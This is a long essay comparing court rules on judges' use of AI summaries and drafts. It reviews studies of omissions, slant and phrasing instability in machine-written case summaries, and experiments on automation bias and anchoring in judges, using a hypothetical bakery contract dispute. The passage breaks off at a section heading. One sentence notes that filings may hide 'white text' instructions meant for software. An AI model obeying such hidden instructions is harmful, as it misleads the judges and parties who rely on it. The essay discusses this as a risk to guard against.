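The reasoning therefore carries over fairly well to draft rulings, less well to reports that propose an outcome, and hardly at all to summaries. The AI Act's classification depends on what the provider intended the tool to do, while the reasoning in SCHUFA depends on what people do with the output. A court that records how often its judges change the substance of a draft would have evidence of how they use it, rather than only being able to assert that they decide for themselves.

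### England and Wales: read the documents

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, dated 8 October 2025, applies to judges in England and Wales and to their staff. It lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, as long as someone takes care that the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots did not reason convincingly, but newer models have made that assessment out of date. It also states, "Judges must always read the underlying documents."

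A judge who followed that literally would have found the bakery's email but saved little time, though a summary can still help a reader navigate 380 pages. The guidance does not define "underlying documents". The phrase could mean the whole file, which would require an independent reading, or only the pages that the summary cites, which would require just a source check and leave page 212 unread. The guidance also leaves open whether the judge should read the file or the summary first, although the order matters because of anchoring.

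Judges in England and Wales generally have no duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Under the guidance, they also don't have to disclose that they used AI for this work, provided they follow the rest of the guidance. The bakery might therefore never learn that a summary existed.

In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which complements the guidance. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools, with data kept in the UK and web access switched off. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, discretion or assessment of the evidence (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of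 AI*). Courts had already piloted AI for summaries, chronologies and document analysis, partly to learn how much human checking these uses need.

The ban on displacing the assessment of evidence is hard to apply when software leaves evidence out. A judge would surely notice if software declared a witness unreliable. But a judge who approves a summary that omits the email doesn't know it is missing, and the omission displaces the assessment of that email just as effectively.

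Witnesses may soon face a stricter rule than judges on disclosing AI use. Later in October the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on civil procedure, recommended that witness statements and expert reports declare any use of AI in their preparation, as Legal Futures (2026) reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*. An engineer giving evidence about the oven would have to declare that AI helped with the report, but the judge could read an AI summary of that report without disclosing it.

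### The Council of Europe: go slowly and tell the parties

CEPEJ's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* (2025) ("Guidelines on the use of generative artificial intelligence for courts") deal with preliminary reports directly. CEPEJ accepts that software could summarise pleadings, match each defence to the claim it answers, and prepare reports on where the parties agree and disagree. It wants courts to introduce these uses in stages:

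1. Administrative work, such as extracting names, dates and amounts.
2. Chronological markers for large files, matching of arguments between pleadings, and help with routine orders.
3. Structured summaries, then preparatory reports and, last of all, draft decisions in highly standardised procedures.

Courts need good results from the earlier stages before they begin the third. Each step within the third stage needs its own approval and a plan for reversing it. CEPEJ would run the pilots in areas such as payment orders and standard fines, with purely documentary evidence. A dispute over the meaning of clause 14 would come late in this sequence, if at all.

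In CEPEJ's October 2025 survey, 46% of 33 respondents said their courts already used generative AI, most commonly for summaries and other editorial support. Of those reporting use, 74% mentioned standard products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, although the guidelines favor tools built for courts.

CEPEJ confines generative AI to auxiliary or preparatory tasks and keeps legal reasoning and the evaluation of evidence for the judge. Judges must examine every output carefully before using it. They may refuse to receive suggestions, and they don't have to justify departing from one. This last rule matters because a busy judge would have an incentive to agree with the software if disagreeing meant writing extra reasons. CEPEJ also warns of a "bubble effect", in which an impressed judge stops consulting the underlying documents. It proposes training as the remedy, which is weaker than the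 English duty to read.

It gives the parties more protection than England does. They have the right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted, and CEPEJ's list of fair-trial safeguards includes equal access for all parties to AI-generated results. Read literally, that would give the bakery's lawyer access to the oven report. The fair-trial case law on the duty to disclose preparatory reports concerns reports written by people.

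At least one of CEPEJ's demands, to allow only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision process, looks unworkable for now. Large language models probably can't meet that standard if courts read it strictly, so it would exclude most of the tools that the guidelines describe. More guidance may follow, since by March 2026 the Council of Europe's advisory council of judges (CCJE) had collected replies for an opinion on AI in judicial decision making. The replies are published in its *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026).

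### The United States: tiers and an unfinished rulebook

American courts have no single rule on AI. The R Street Institute, a think tank, summarises four risk tiers from the National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts. Drafting emails carries minimal risk. Legal research and drafting opinions carry moderate risk and call for "active accuracy verification". Pretrial risk assessments and sentencing recommendations are high-risk and need human review and a human decision. Automated decisions on matters such as imprisonment or family relations are unacceptable.

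A draft opinion is thus a moderate risk in the American scheme, while the European Commission would treat a drafting tool as high-risk even for small claims. The two schemes partly measure different things, since the American tiers rank uses by their potential to violate constitutional rights and the Commission considers how close a use is to the judge's decision. Even so, the moderate tier seems too low for a draft that could make the bakery lose its whole claim. Verifying accuracy also mainly catches misstatements, so the oven report would pass.

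Legislation has not filled the gap. In January 2026 the California Senate passed SB 574, which R Street describes as barring judges from delegating decision-making authority to AI. The clause seems to have been written for arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties appoint, and Senate passage alone does not make the bill law. Even if enacted, a ban on delegation would settle little about case preparation, because a judge who signs an AI's draft can say they never delegated the decision.

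According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, California's rule 10.430 requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy for its staff and for judges' non-judicial tasks. A separate standard, 10.80, covers judges' work on cases.

The judiciary's attempt to write national rules for AI has stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Law360 reports in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials are close to shelving the project, despite vivid examples of the risks, including rulings that federal judges had to withdraw.

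### Bans, logs and declarations

New South Wales restricts AI at a much earlier stage. Its Supreme Court's guidelines for judges, issued in November 2024 under Chief Justice Bell, bar them from using generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment or to assess or analyse evidence in preparation for those reasons. Of these regimes, this one addresses the oven problem most clearly, because the ban covers the stage at which the email disappeared. But judges also lose the help with long files that Vos values.

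The High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibits the use of AI for decisions and legal reasoning. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, Kerala's courts must also log every use of an AI tool and how a person verified the result. Brazil is more permissive and lets judges use AI for support as long as they remain responsible for the final decision.

Rules on telling the parties about AI use vary just as much. Judges in New Zealand need not disclose their use of generative AI, while judges in Colombia must disclose whether, how and with which tools they used it in a decision. South Korean guidelines require judges in criminal cases to give enough information about AI use that significantly affects the right to a defence.

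The Philippines has one of the most detailed formats for disclosing AI use. Its Supreme Court adopted a framework in February 2026 that allows technology to support human judgment but not replace it, according to the Manila Bulletin's *SC adopts framework on AI use in judiciary* (2026). Disclosure is required only "in appropriate instances". The law firm Cruz Marcelo explains that a required disclosure must name the tool and version, the purpose and extent of its use, and the degree of human control. It must also confirm that the court has preserved the output for later inspection.

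| Regime | May AI summarise? | May it draft? | Must the judge read the file? | Must the parties be told? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, probably as high-risk | Yes, as high-risk | Not expressly | Yes, individuals, for high-risk tools |
| England and Wales | Yes, with checks | No express ban, but AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Yes | Generally not |
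| CEPEJ guidelines | Yes, at a late stage | Only in highly standardised procedures | Training warns against neglecting it | Yes |
| US National Center for State Courts' tiers | Meeting notes, yes; case files are not among the examples | Yes, with active verification | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| New South Wales | Not to analyse evidence for a judgment | No | In effect, yes | No express duty |

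The duty to read and the duty to tell the parties protect against omissions in different ways. Reading protects even a party without a lawyer, but nobody can tell from a judgment whether the judge reached page 212. A duty to tell the parties is easier to enforce, because they can see whether the judgment contains a declaration. But a statement that "AI assisted with the summary of the facts" would give the bakery's lawyer nothing to correct. To correct an omission, she needs to see the summary itself before the judge decides.

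## Tests of machine-written case summaries

If the bakery's lawyer could compare a machine-written summary with the file, she would probably find more left out than made up. Researchers have checked such text for faults before judges edit it, using court files, published judgments and real asylum interviews. Each of the five main kinds of fault could appear in the oven report.

| Fault | How it might look in the oven report | How a reader could find it |
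| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented content | "The bakery agreed by telephone to a later date", although the file records no such call | Look for a page that supports it |
| Misattribution | "The bakery accepts that it gave no notice in time", which only the supplier wrote | Check who wrote the cited page |
| Omission | No mention of the email of 4 March | Read the file independently |
| Slant | Two paragraphs on clause 14 and half a line on lost sales; the supplier "explains" and the bakery "alleges" | Compare the wording and space for each party |
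| Dependence on phrasing or order | "No" to "Was there notice under clause 14?", but "yes, on 4 March" to "Did the bakery complain in writing?" | Run the software again with the question reworded or the documents in another order |

These faults can overlap. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on summaries of financial texts, counts a dropped qualifier as a hallucination, the usual word for content that the source doesn't support. If the supplier's manager wrote that the email "may have reached our sales team" and the report states that it did, the software has made an unsupported claim by leaving out two words.

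### More missing than made up

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had twelve models summarise 100 US civil-rights cases from their documents. Of these cases, 83 were filed in 2025, and the longest files were the length of several novels. Legal experts had already summarised each case for a public archive. A grading model compared the model's summary with the experts' by extracting up to 26 kinds of item from each, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought.

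The best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55% of the items in the expert's summary (recall), and 67% of the items in its own summary matched the expert's (precision). The unmatched third includes any true facts that the expert left out, so it does not measure how often the model invented facts. Some of the expert's items may be missing because the models wrote shorter summaries. On the longest cases, most of the commercial models wrote 500 to 800 words, while the experts wrote about 1,200.

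Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. Settlement terms appeared in only eight of the cases, usually near the end of the documents. The bakery's email is more like a settlement term than a filing date, since nothing else in the file repeats what it says.

When a model read each file in pieces and updated a running list, recall was 28 points higher than the average for the top five models' summaries. But wrong entries stayed on the list from one piece to the next. A court might well accept wrong entries in an issue list in return for higher recall, because a judge can check entries against their sources and strike out the wrong ones.

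Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, separated omissions from factual errors more clearly. They had eight small, freely downloadable models summarise 1,049 Canadian court opinions in which annotators had marked the issues, reasons and conclusions. GPT-4o broke these passages into single facts, and a grading model labelled each fact as covered, missing or wrong in the summary. Depending on the model and the grader, 28% to 56% of the facts were missing and 2% to 6% were wrong. The method checks only facts taken from the opinion, so it would not count an invented detail, such as a telephone call that never took place.

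The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of each opinion. The email is on page 212 of 380, just past the middle, so moving it to the front of the bundle might be enough to get it into the report. The models also covered conclusions better than issues and reasons, which helps little when the case file has no conclusion yet.

Newer models have surpassed all twenty of these, so the exact rates are out of date. But *OmitEHR* (November 2026), a study of hospital records, suggests that omissions are still a problem. It describes a detector trained on older, doctor-written summaries to identify which facts doctors tend to include. The detector searched AI summaries of 25 hospital stays for gaps, and clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 medically meaningful omissions per summary. It cost at most 13 cents a summary. A court could try the same method with its clerks' old reports, but the oven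 email would be difficult to catch because its importance comes from one clause in one contract.

### Automatic graders have the same blind spot

Most of these rates come from language models that grade other models' work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested such graders on clinical notes by pairing each intact note with a damaged copy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the grader scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the copy contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. The best version did somewhat better when a fact was missing entirely than when part of it remained. Software may therefore be more likely to miss the error in a report that says "the bakery complained" but omits the date than in one that leaves out the complaint altogether.

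*GAVEL* and *ARC* reduce this problem by giving the grader a list of what the summary should include. For a new case, someone would have to read the file to write that list.

Graders also raise false alarms. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of answers based on Canadian case law, about 60% of the errors that the grader flagged were the grader's own mistakes. Another 8% of the flagged errors were true facts that the model had credited to the wrong document. This figure doesn't measure how often models confuse one party's claim with the other's, and few measured rates of that exist.

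*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test built on Korean judicial work, gives an example of a related confusion. The Korean Supreme Court had rejected a lower court's reasoning and sent the case back, but the model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but left out the rebuttal and the evidence behind the finding. Both models were assessing ready-made summaries, the skill a court relies on if it uses one model to check another.

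### Slant follows the instruction

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) measured slant in machine-written case summaries. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarised 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The instructions told the model to act as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side, or gave it no role. Two other models checked which facts each summary included. The slant score was the share of facts favourable to one party that the summary included, minus the share of unfavourable facts that it included.

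By this measure, the slant was small. In criminal cases, summaries written for a defence lawyer leaned towards the defendant by one to four percentage points. Summaries written with no assigned role leaned the same way by almost five points, but the results varied by more than that between combinations of models. In private-law cases, the two graders disagreed about which way summaries for the claimant's lawyer leaned.

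Human raters found a much stronger effect than the count of facts showed. Three raters with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. Emphasis and word choice may explain the gap, since counting facts doesn't measure them. The models were also partly following instructions, because the defence prompt asked for arguments supporting the client. Summaries written for a judge were closer to balanced.

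A court's own instruction can have a similar effect without naming a side. The neutral-sounding instruction "Check whether the claim meets the notice requirement in clause 14" directs the software to examine the supplier's best defence but leaves out the bakery's answer to it.

### The same question in other words

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reanalysed an experiment by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who had put 2,000 rephrasings of each of five legal questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. From Choi's published figures, they calculated how often the model's verdict changed sides:

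| Question | Share of rephrasings that flip the verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Most stable | At most 1.8% |
| Second | At most 3.0% |
| Third | 2–9% |
| The two least stable | 28–52% and 31–47% |

All five questions came from hard-fought appeals, so answers to routine questions probably flip less often. Some of the instability may come from the measurement. For one question, the estimated share of rephrasings that flipped the answer was at least 28% under one way of reading the model's confidence and at most 3.5% under another.

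There is other evidence that consistency depends partly on the question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three older models on 500 legal disputes, and they gave inconsistent answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of them. All three were inconsistent on 24 of the disputes, about twice as many as expected by chance. Presumably some disputes leave more room for either answer. A model should say that the oven arrived on 29 March however the question is worded, but its answers may differ on whether the email counts as notice. A court could run several wordings of a question and flag any disagreement for the judge.

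Which party a question names can also affect a model's answer. Arbel and Hoffman asked models in separate sessions whether one side of a contract dispute should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) varied the wording of questions about 138 insurance scenarios. It warned judges about a system that is wrong a fifth of the time, even if its answers are stable. *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) explains that filings may also contain "white text", instructions that software can read but a person can't see.

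### Why exam scores don't carry over

Many figures quoted about legal AI come from tests that gave the model no case file. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 35% of the references to laws and precedents that OpenAI's o3 made from memory were false. Error rates fell for every model when the researchers supplied the statutes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 scenarios from Indian contract law. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 6.7% of the scenarios, and Meta AI did so in 31.7%.

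Those rates are a poor guide to how well a model summarises a file it is given, because a model can misremember a statute and still copy a date correctly from page 212, or know contract law well and leave that page out. Retrieving documents does not remove the risk of invention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites a study in which leading legal research tools made things up more than 17% of the time, even though they searched a library first. But finding law in a library is also a different task from summarising one case.

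A model may even score well without using the document. Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of three real contracts and had models choose among four versions of what it provided. The models were right 88% of the time when given the rest of the contract and still 68% of the time when given only its title. In a set of 119 contracts, accuracy was 94% where the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule and 60% where it reversed the rule. A summariser that relied on what contracts usually provide could describe clause 14 as an ordinary notice clause and omit the seven-day limit.

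### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The nearest official test on real files is the *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The ministry tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. The tool used a model based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The trial ran in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two offices chosen because they were available. Staff with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group logged 95.

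Specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The 9% is hard to compare with the results of the legal tests because the evaluation does not separate the two faults, and because it counts rejected summaries whereas the legal tests count missing facts.

Staff who used the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction in time. In the survey after the first phase, 77% of respondents said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (about six of the 26 respondents) were not fully confident in it. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the trial simple. Some users said this slowed them down, and it also made checking the summary against the transcript slower.

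In a sample of cases, the Home Office found similar decision quality in both groups. The specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so this is evidence only about screened summaries. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the 9% was spread across nationalities, languages or complex cases. Another objection, in a legal opinion covered by the immigration-law information service EIN, is that asylum seekers don't see the summaries, so they can't correct them.

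In *Asylum*, the minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament that the tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. Asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that staff regularly check interviews and decisions. Norris did not mention specialists screening each summary, as they had in the trial.

### No agreed summary of a contested case

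Even trained readers disagree about what a good summary contains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the Swiss raters reached 0.47 on which criminal-law summaries favoured the defence, and 0.28 on the equivalent question in private law. For *ARC*, two legal experts scored how well 90 summaries covered the arguments and reached 0.46. Agreement rose to about 0.6 when Elaraby and Litman dropped the three summaries on which the experts differed most. A fixed checklist doesn't resolve this disagreement, since 78% of the expert summaries in *GAVEL* contained facts outside the checklist's 26 items.

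Published judgments make the task look more settled than it is. As Cho and colleagues note, a Swiss judgment records only facts that were undisputed or proved, so a court has already done much of the selecting. Nobody has done that for the oven file. The bakery's lawyer would open with the email, while the supplier's lawyer would list it among general complaints about the delay, arguing that it was never notice. Anyone who writes the model answer for a test has to choose between these treatments, and that choice comes close to deciding what clause 14 means. A test can score whether a summary dates the email correctly and quotes it accurately, but a score for how prominently the summary features the email measures agreement with whoever wrote the model answer.

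## Experiments on automation bias and anchoring

A summary that leaves out the bakery's email does harm only if the judge relies on the summary. Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance for decades, mostly in people with no legal training. They have also tested anchoring on hundreds of sitting judges.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

In the late 1990s the American psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch several gauges while doing other work in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computerised aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The aid was usually right, and students could check it against the gauges, which were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the gauges. Some also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though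 the gauges contradicted it.

The oven report can lead a judge to make both mistakes, because its flag is wrong advice and nothing in it prompts the judge to look for the email. The students had an easier task because the gauge they needed was always on the screen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that governments set up after the 2023 AI summit in Britain, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

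A court can control some of the effort needed to check and correct a draft. Links that open the bundle at the cited page make it quicker to check sources. Correcting a draft takes longer if judges must explain every departure from it, a duty CEPEJ would not impose.

Early experience with a system also strongly shapes how people use it later, according to Bengio and colleagues. A judge whose first thirty reports are accurate may not open the bundle for the thirty-first. One proposed remedy is a "reliance drill", which tests whether an organisation's staff depend too much on the software. A court could run one by removing a decisive letter from the report on a closed case and seeing who notices. Another proposal is to make people more accountable for their decisions. Judges already answer to the parties and to a higher court, so it is unclear how much this would add unless someone also looks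 at how they checked the report.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which participants, like judges who receive machine-written reports, knew that the AI was mostly reliable but sometimes wrong. Participants answered two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answer was right 75% of the time.

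In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. For each question, they stated how likely they thought each answer was, discussed the question with an OpenAI model, and answered again. Before the discussion, half read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

Participants in the second experiment had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each one, they read the AI's reasoned answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to check. A separate group of ten did the research without AI.

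| Experiment | What participants had | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Their own knowledge | 55% |
| First | A discussion with the AI | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then the discussion | 73% |
| Second | The AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second | The same, plus an AI-written list of points to check | 73% |
| Second | Online research without AI | 73% |

Someone who accepted the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%, so spending twenty minutes researching each question made participants no more accurate than if they had always deferred to the AI. The research did make them more confident in the AI's answer, including when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. Participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer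 showed the same pattern.

This is probably the most worrying result for a court that relies on source checks. A judge who looks up ten page references in the oven report finds that all ten statements are accurate, and so feels surer of the report's conclusion.

Reading arguments for both answers reduced how far people moved towards the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues measured this movement in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that a participant gave to the AI's answer. The average rise was 1.60 without the two arguments and 1.07 with them. Someone who started at 50% would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate. That finding needs repeating, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the arguments made no significant difference to overall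 accuracy. Opposing lawyers might do better than these paired arguments, since each has a reason to search the file on a client's behalf.

Questioning the AI sometimes worked too. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model eventually gave the right answer. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of it, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong. The oven report contains no contradictions, because the only document that conflicts with it is missing.

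The list of points to check did not help. Experts thought that only about 40% of the points were likely to help a non-expert. Newer models would presumably produce better lists, but a court would need to test that before judges relied on a model to identify which parts of its own report to doubt.

The participants were not judges, and a judge would immediately reject some wrong answers about contract law. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and found signs that people had done well by answering what they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. That strategy works for a judge on points of law, but it fails on the contents of the case file, because a judge who has not read the file knows no more about it than anyone else who hasn't.

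### Irrelevant numbers and sitting judges

For their 2001 article *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave hypothetical cases to 167 US federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the preliminary work in federal courts. In one case, a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff and the company admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the company argued that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous, and nearly all of these judges denied it.

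*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports an experiment in which some judges saw a motion containing a number that they rejected as far too low. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion. The rejected number cut the average award by 29%.

The three researchers have since run many similar experiments at judges' conferences. In each, they gave the judges the same case but varied one detail.

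| Judges | What the researchers changed | Without the change | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative law judges, US | The plaintiff mentions a $415,300 award on a TV show | $6,250 (median) | $50,000 (median) |
| New trial judges, New York | The case has a damages cap of $750,000 | $100,000 (median) | $250,000 (median) |
| Trial judges, Canada | A reminder of the legal cap, over 330,000 Canadian dollars | $57,500 (median) | $85,000 (median) |
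| Mostly state trial judges, US | The judge sets the sentence in months instead of years | 9.7 years (average) | 5.5 years (average) |
| New military judges, US | The judge sentences a minor case before a manslaughter | 8.5 years for the manslaughter (average) | 6.7 years (average) |

The strength of the effect varies. Judges in Arizona and the Netherlands also sentenced two unrelated defendants, and the order of the two cases changed their sentences for the minor crime but not for the manslaughter.

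Rachlinski and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that many of these numbers could have given the judges relevant information. A defendant who brings up a damages cap may be afraid of a large award, and in Canada almost the whole effect came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap. Two experiments address this objection by using numbers that could carry no information about the case. German judges rolled dice before they sentenced a robber, and the total influenced the sentence. In a study of 563 judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026, *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*) found that even a street address affected decisions.

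A figure in a machine-written draft is different because it usually does carry information. Suppose the bakery claims €18,000 for lost sales and the draft proposes €6,000. A judge who moves towards €6,000 may be acting sensibly if the software has a good record. But the judge would probably also move towards a figure that came from a misread invoice.

Anchoring effects are typically moderate to large. Palo Alto University's research summary *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* cites a meta-analysis of legal experiments with a control group, which found an effect of *d* = 0.58, meaning the anchor shifted the average answer by 0.58 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average answer from people who saw a high anchor of that strength would be higher than about 72% of answers from people who saw no anchor. The meta-analysis also found some signs of publication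 bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Does anchoring work on words?

Nearly all of the experiments on judges used numbers, but the oven report would mislead the judge mainly through its account of the facts. Whether the results apply to factual accounts depends on why anchoring happens, which psychologists disagree about. One theory is that people start from the anchor and are too lazy to move far enough away from it. Another is that considering the anchor brings to mind evidence that fits it. Rachlinski and colleagues lean towards a third, that an anchor distorts only the scale people use to answer. For example, people who have just estimated a raccoon's weight in pounds give a lower weight for a giraffe than they otherwise would, but their estimates of its height stay the same.

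If the third theory is right, a draft could distort the amount the bakery receives without changing how the judge reads the email. The second theory would be worse for the bakery, because a judge who starts by asking whether notice was missing would think first of evidence that it was missing. There is therefore strong evidence that a draft can shift the amount a judge awards, but the claim that it can change how the judge reads a letter rests more on the confirmation-bias experiments.

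Remedies for anchoring have had limited success even when the anchor is a number. Rachlinski and colleagues asked 242 Ohio judges to compensate a teacher who had lost an arm. The median award was $750,000 when the plaintiff mentioned no other award, $500,000 when the plaintiff mentioned a $150,000 award from television, and $1 million when the award mentioned was $10 million. Half of the judges also read about three real awards for other injuries, which the researchers hoped would give them a better sense of scale. Among these judges, the high figure no longer changed the median, but the low one still reduced it by $250,000, and awards rose overall.

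In another of the team's experiments, asking judges to explain their decisions did not weaken the effect of an irrelevant number. This is evidence against the idea that a duty to give reasons will correct for a bad draft. The researchers wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that adding a second anchor on the other side doesn't work either. They suggested that judges avoid seeing misleading anchors where they can, or rely on sensible guidelines. For a judge with a machine-written draft, avoiding anchors would mean reaching a provisional view from the file before opening the draft.

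### Summaries that change readers' minds

The clearest experiment on machine summaries tested shopping decisions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States whether they would buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either Amazon's AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers made opposite versions of the summaries by changing only the judgments in them, so that a camera's "fast" autofocus became "slow".

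People's opinions moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. Order mattered most. A summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and they often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. A judge who sincerely reports that a summary made no difference could be making the same mistake.

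Wang and colleagues expected people to side with the summary when it conflicted with the reviews, but people sided more with the reviews. This is somewhat encouraging for courts, because it shows that reading the original material can undo a first impression, at least when that material is a few reviews on the same screen. The English guidance that judges must read the underlying documents fits this result, though it would be stronger if it required judges to read the documents first.

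A summary can also mislead through its tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and another model classified each text as positive, negative or neutral. The summary was classified differently from its source in about 22% of cases. In the interviews, one of the most common changes was from negative to neutral, much as "we are turning customers away" might become "the bakery raised the delay". All four models are old and most are small, so rates for current models may well be lower. Alessa and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that such changes affect readers. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, people who read summaries of social media discussions wrongly took polarised threads to be balanced.

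Drafts may influence judges more deeply than summaries do. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted towards those in the chatbot's suggestions. A judge who edits a machine-written ruling is doing something similar.

No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges an AI summary or draft with a known error and counted how many decided the case differently because of it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) came closer than most studies because it was done with the Los Angeles Superior Court, on rulings against defendants who never respond.

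### From the conference hall to the courtroom

Because researchers chose at random which judges saw a number, they can be fairly confident that the number caused the difference in awards, but they can't tell how large it would be in a real court. The judges at the conferences read roughly a page of facts, heard no lawyers and knew that nobody would appeal. Rachlinski and colleagues accept that judges probably take less care over a hypothetical plaintiff than over a real one.

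The design of an experiment can also change its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models this formally, giving each judge a default decision, made without the algorithm, and a certain responsiveness to its advice. That responsiveness depends partly on how researchers design the experiment. An effect measured under one design may therefore be wrong for a court that uses the same software differently.

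Evidence from real cases is mixed. Researchers who analysed videotapes of actual jury deliberations concluded that the danger of anchoring on the amounts lawyers ask for had been overstated, since real jurors seemed more sceptical of a plaintiff's demand than mock jurors are. This is encouraging where an opponent can attack the number, but less so for a report that only the judge sees.

A closer parallel to a faulty preliminary report comes from Maryland, where court forms gave trial judges a recommended sentence that was sometimes wrong because of mistakes on the form. The economists Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl compared the recommendations with the sentences judges imposed and found that the mistakes had influenced the sentences.

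## Experiments on AI help with legal review

A reviewer who relies on software will accept some of its mistakes, but if the software is usually right, the review may still improve overall. The closest test of this in legal work is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a July 2026 study by researchers at Stanford and the University of Chicago. They worked with judges and staff of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so there is usually no defendant to point out faults in the claimant's papers.

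### Four minutes for 55 pages

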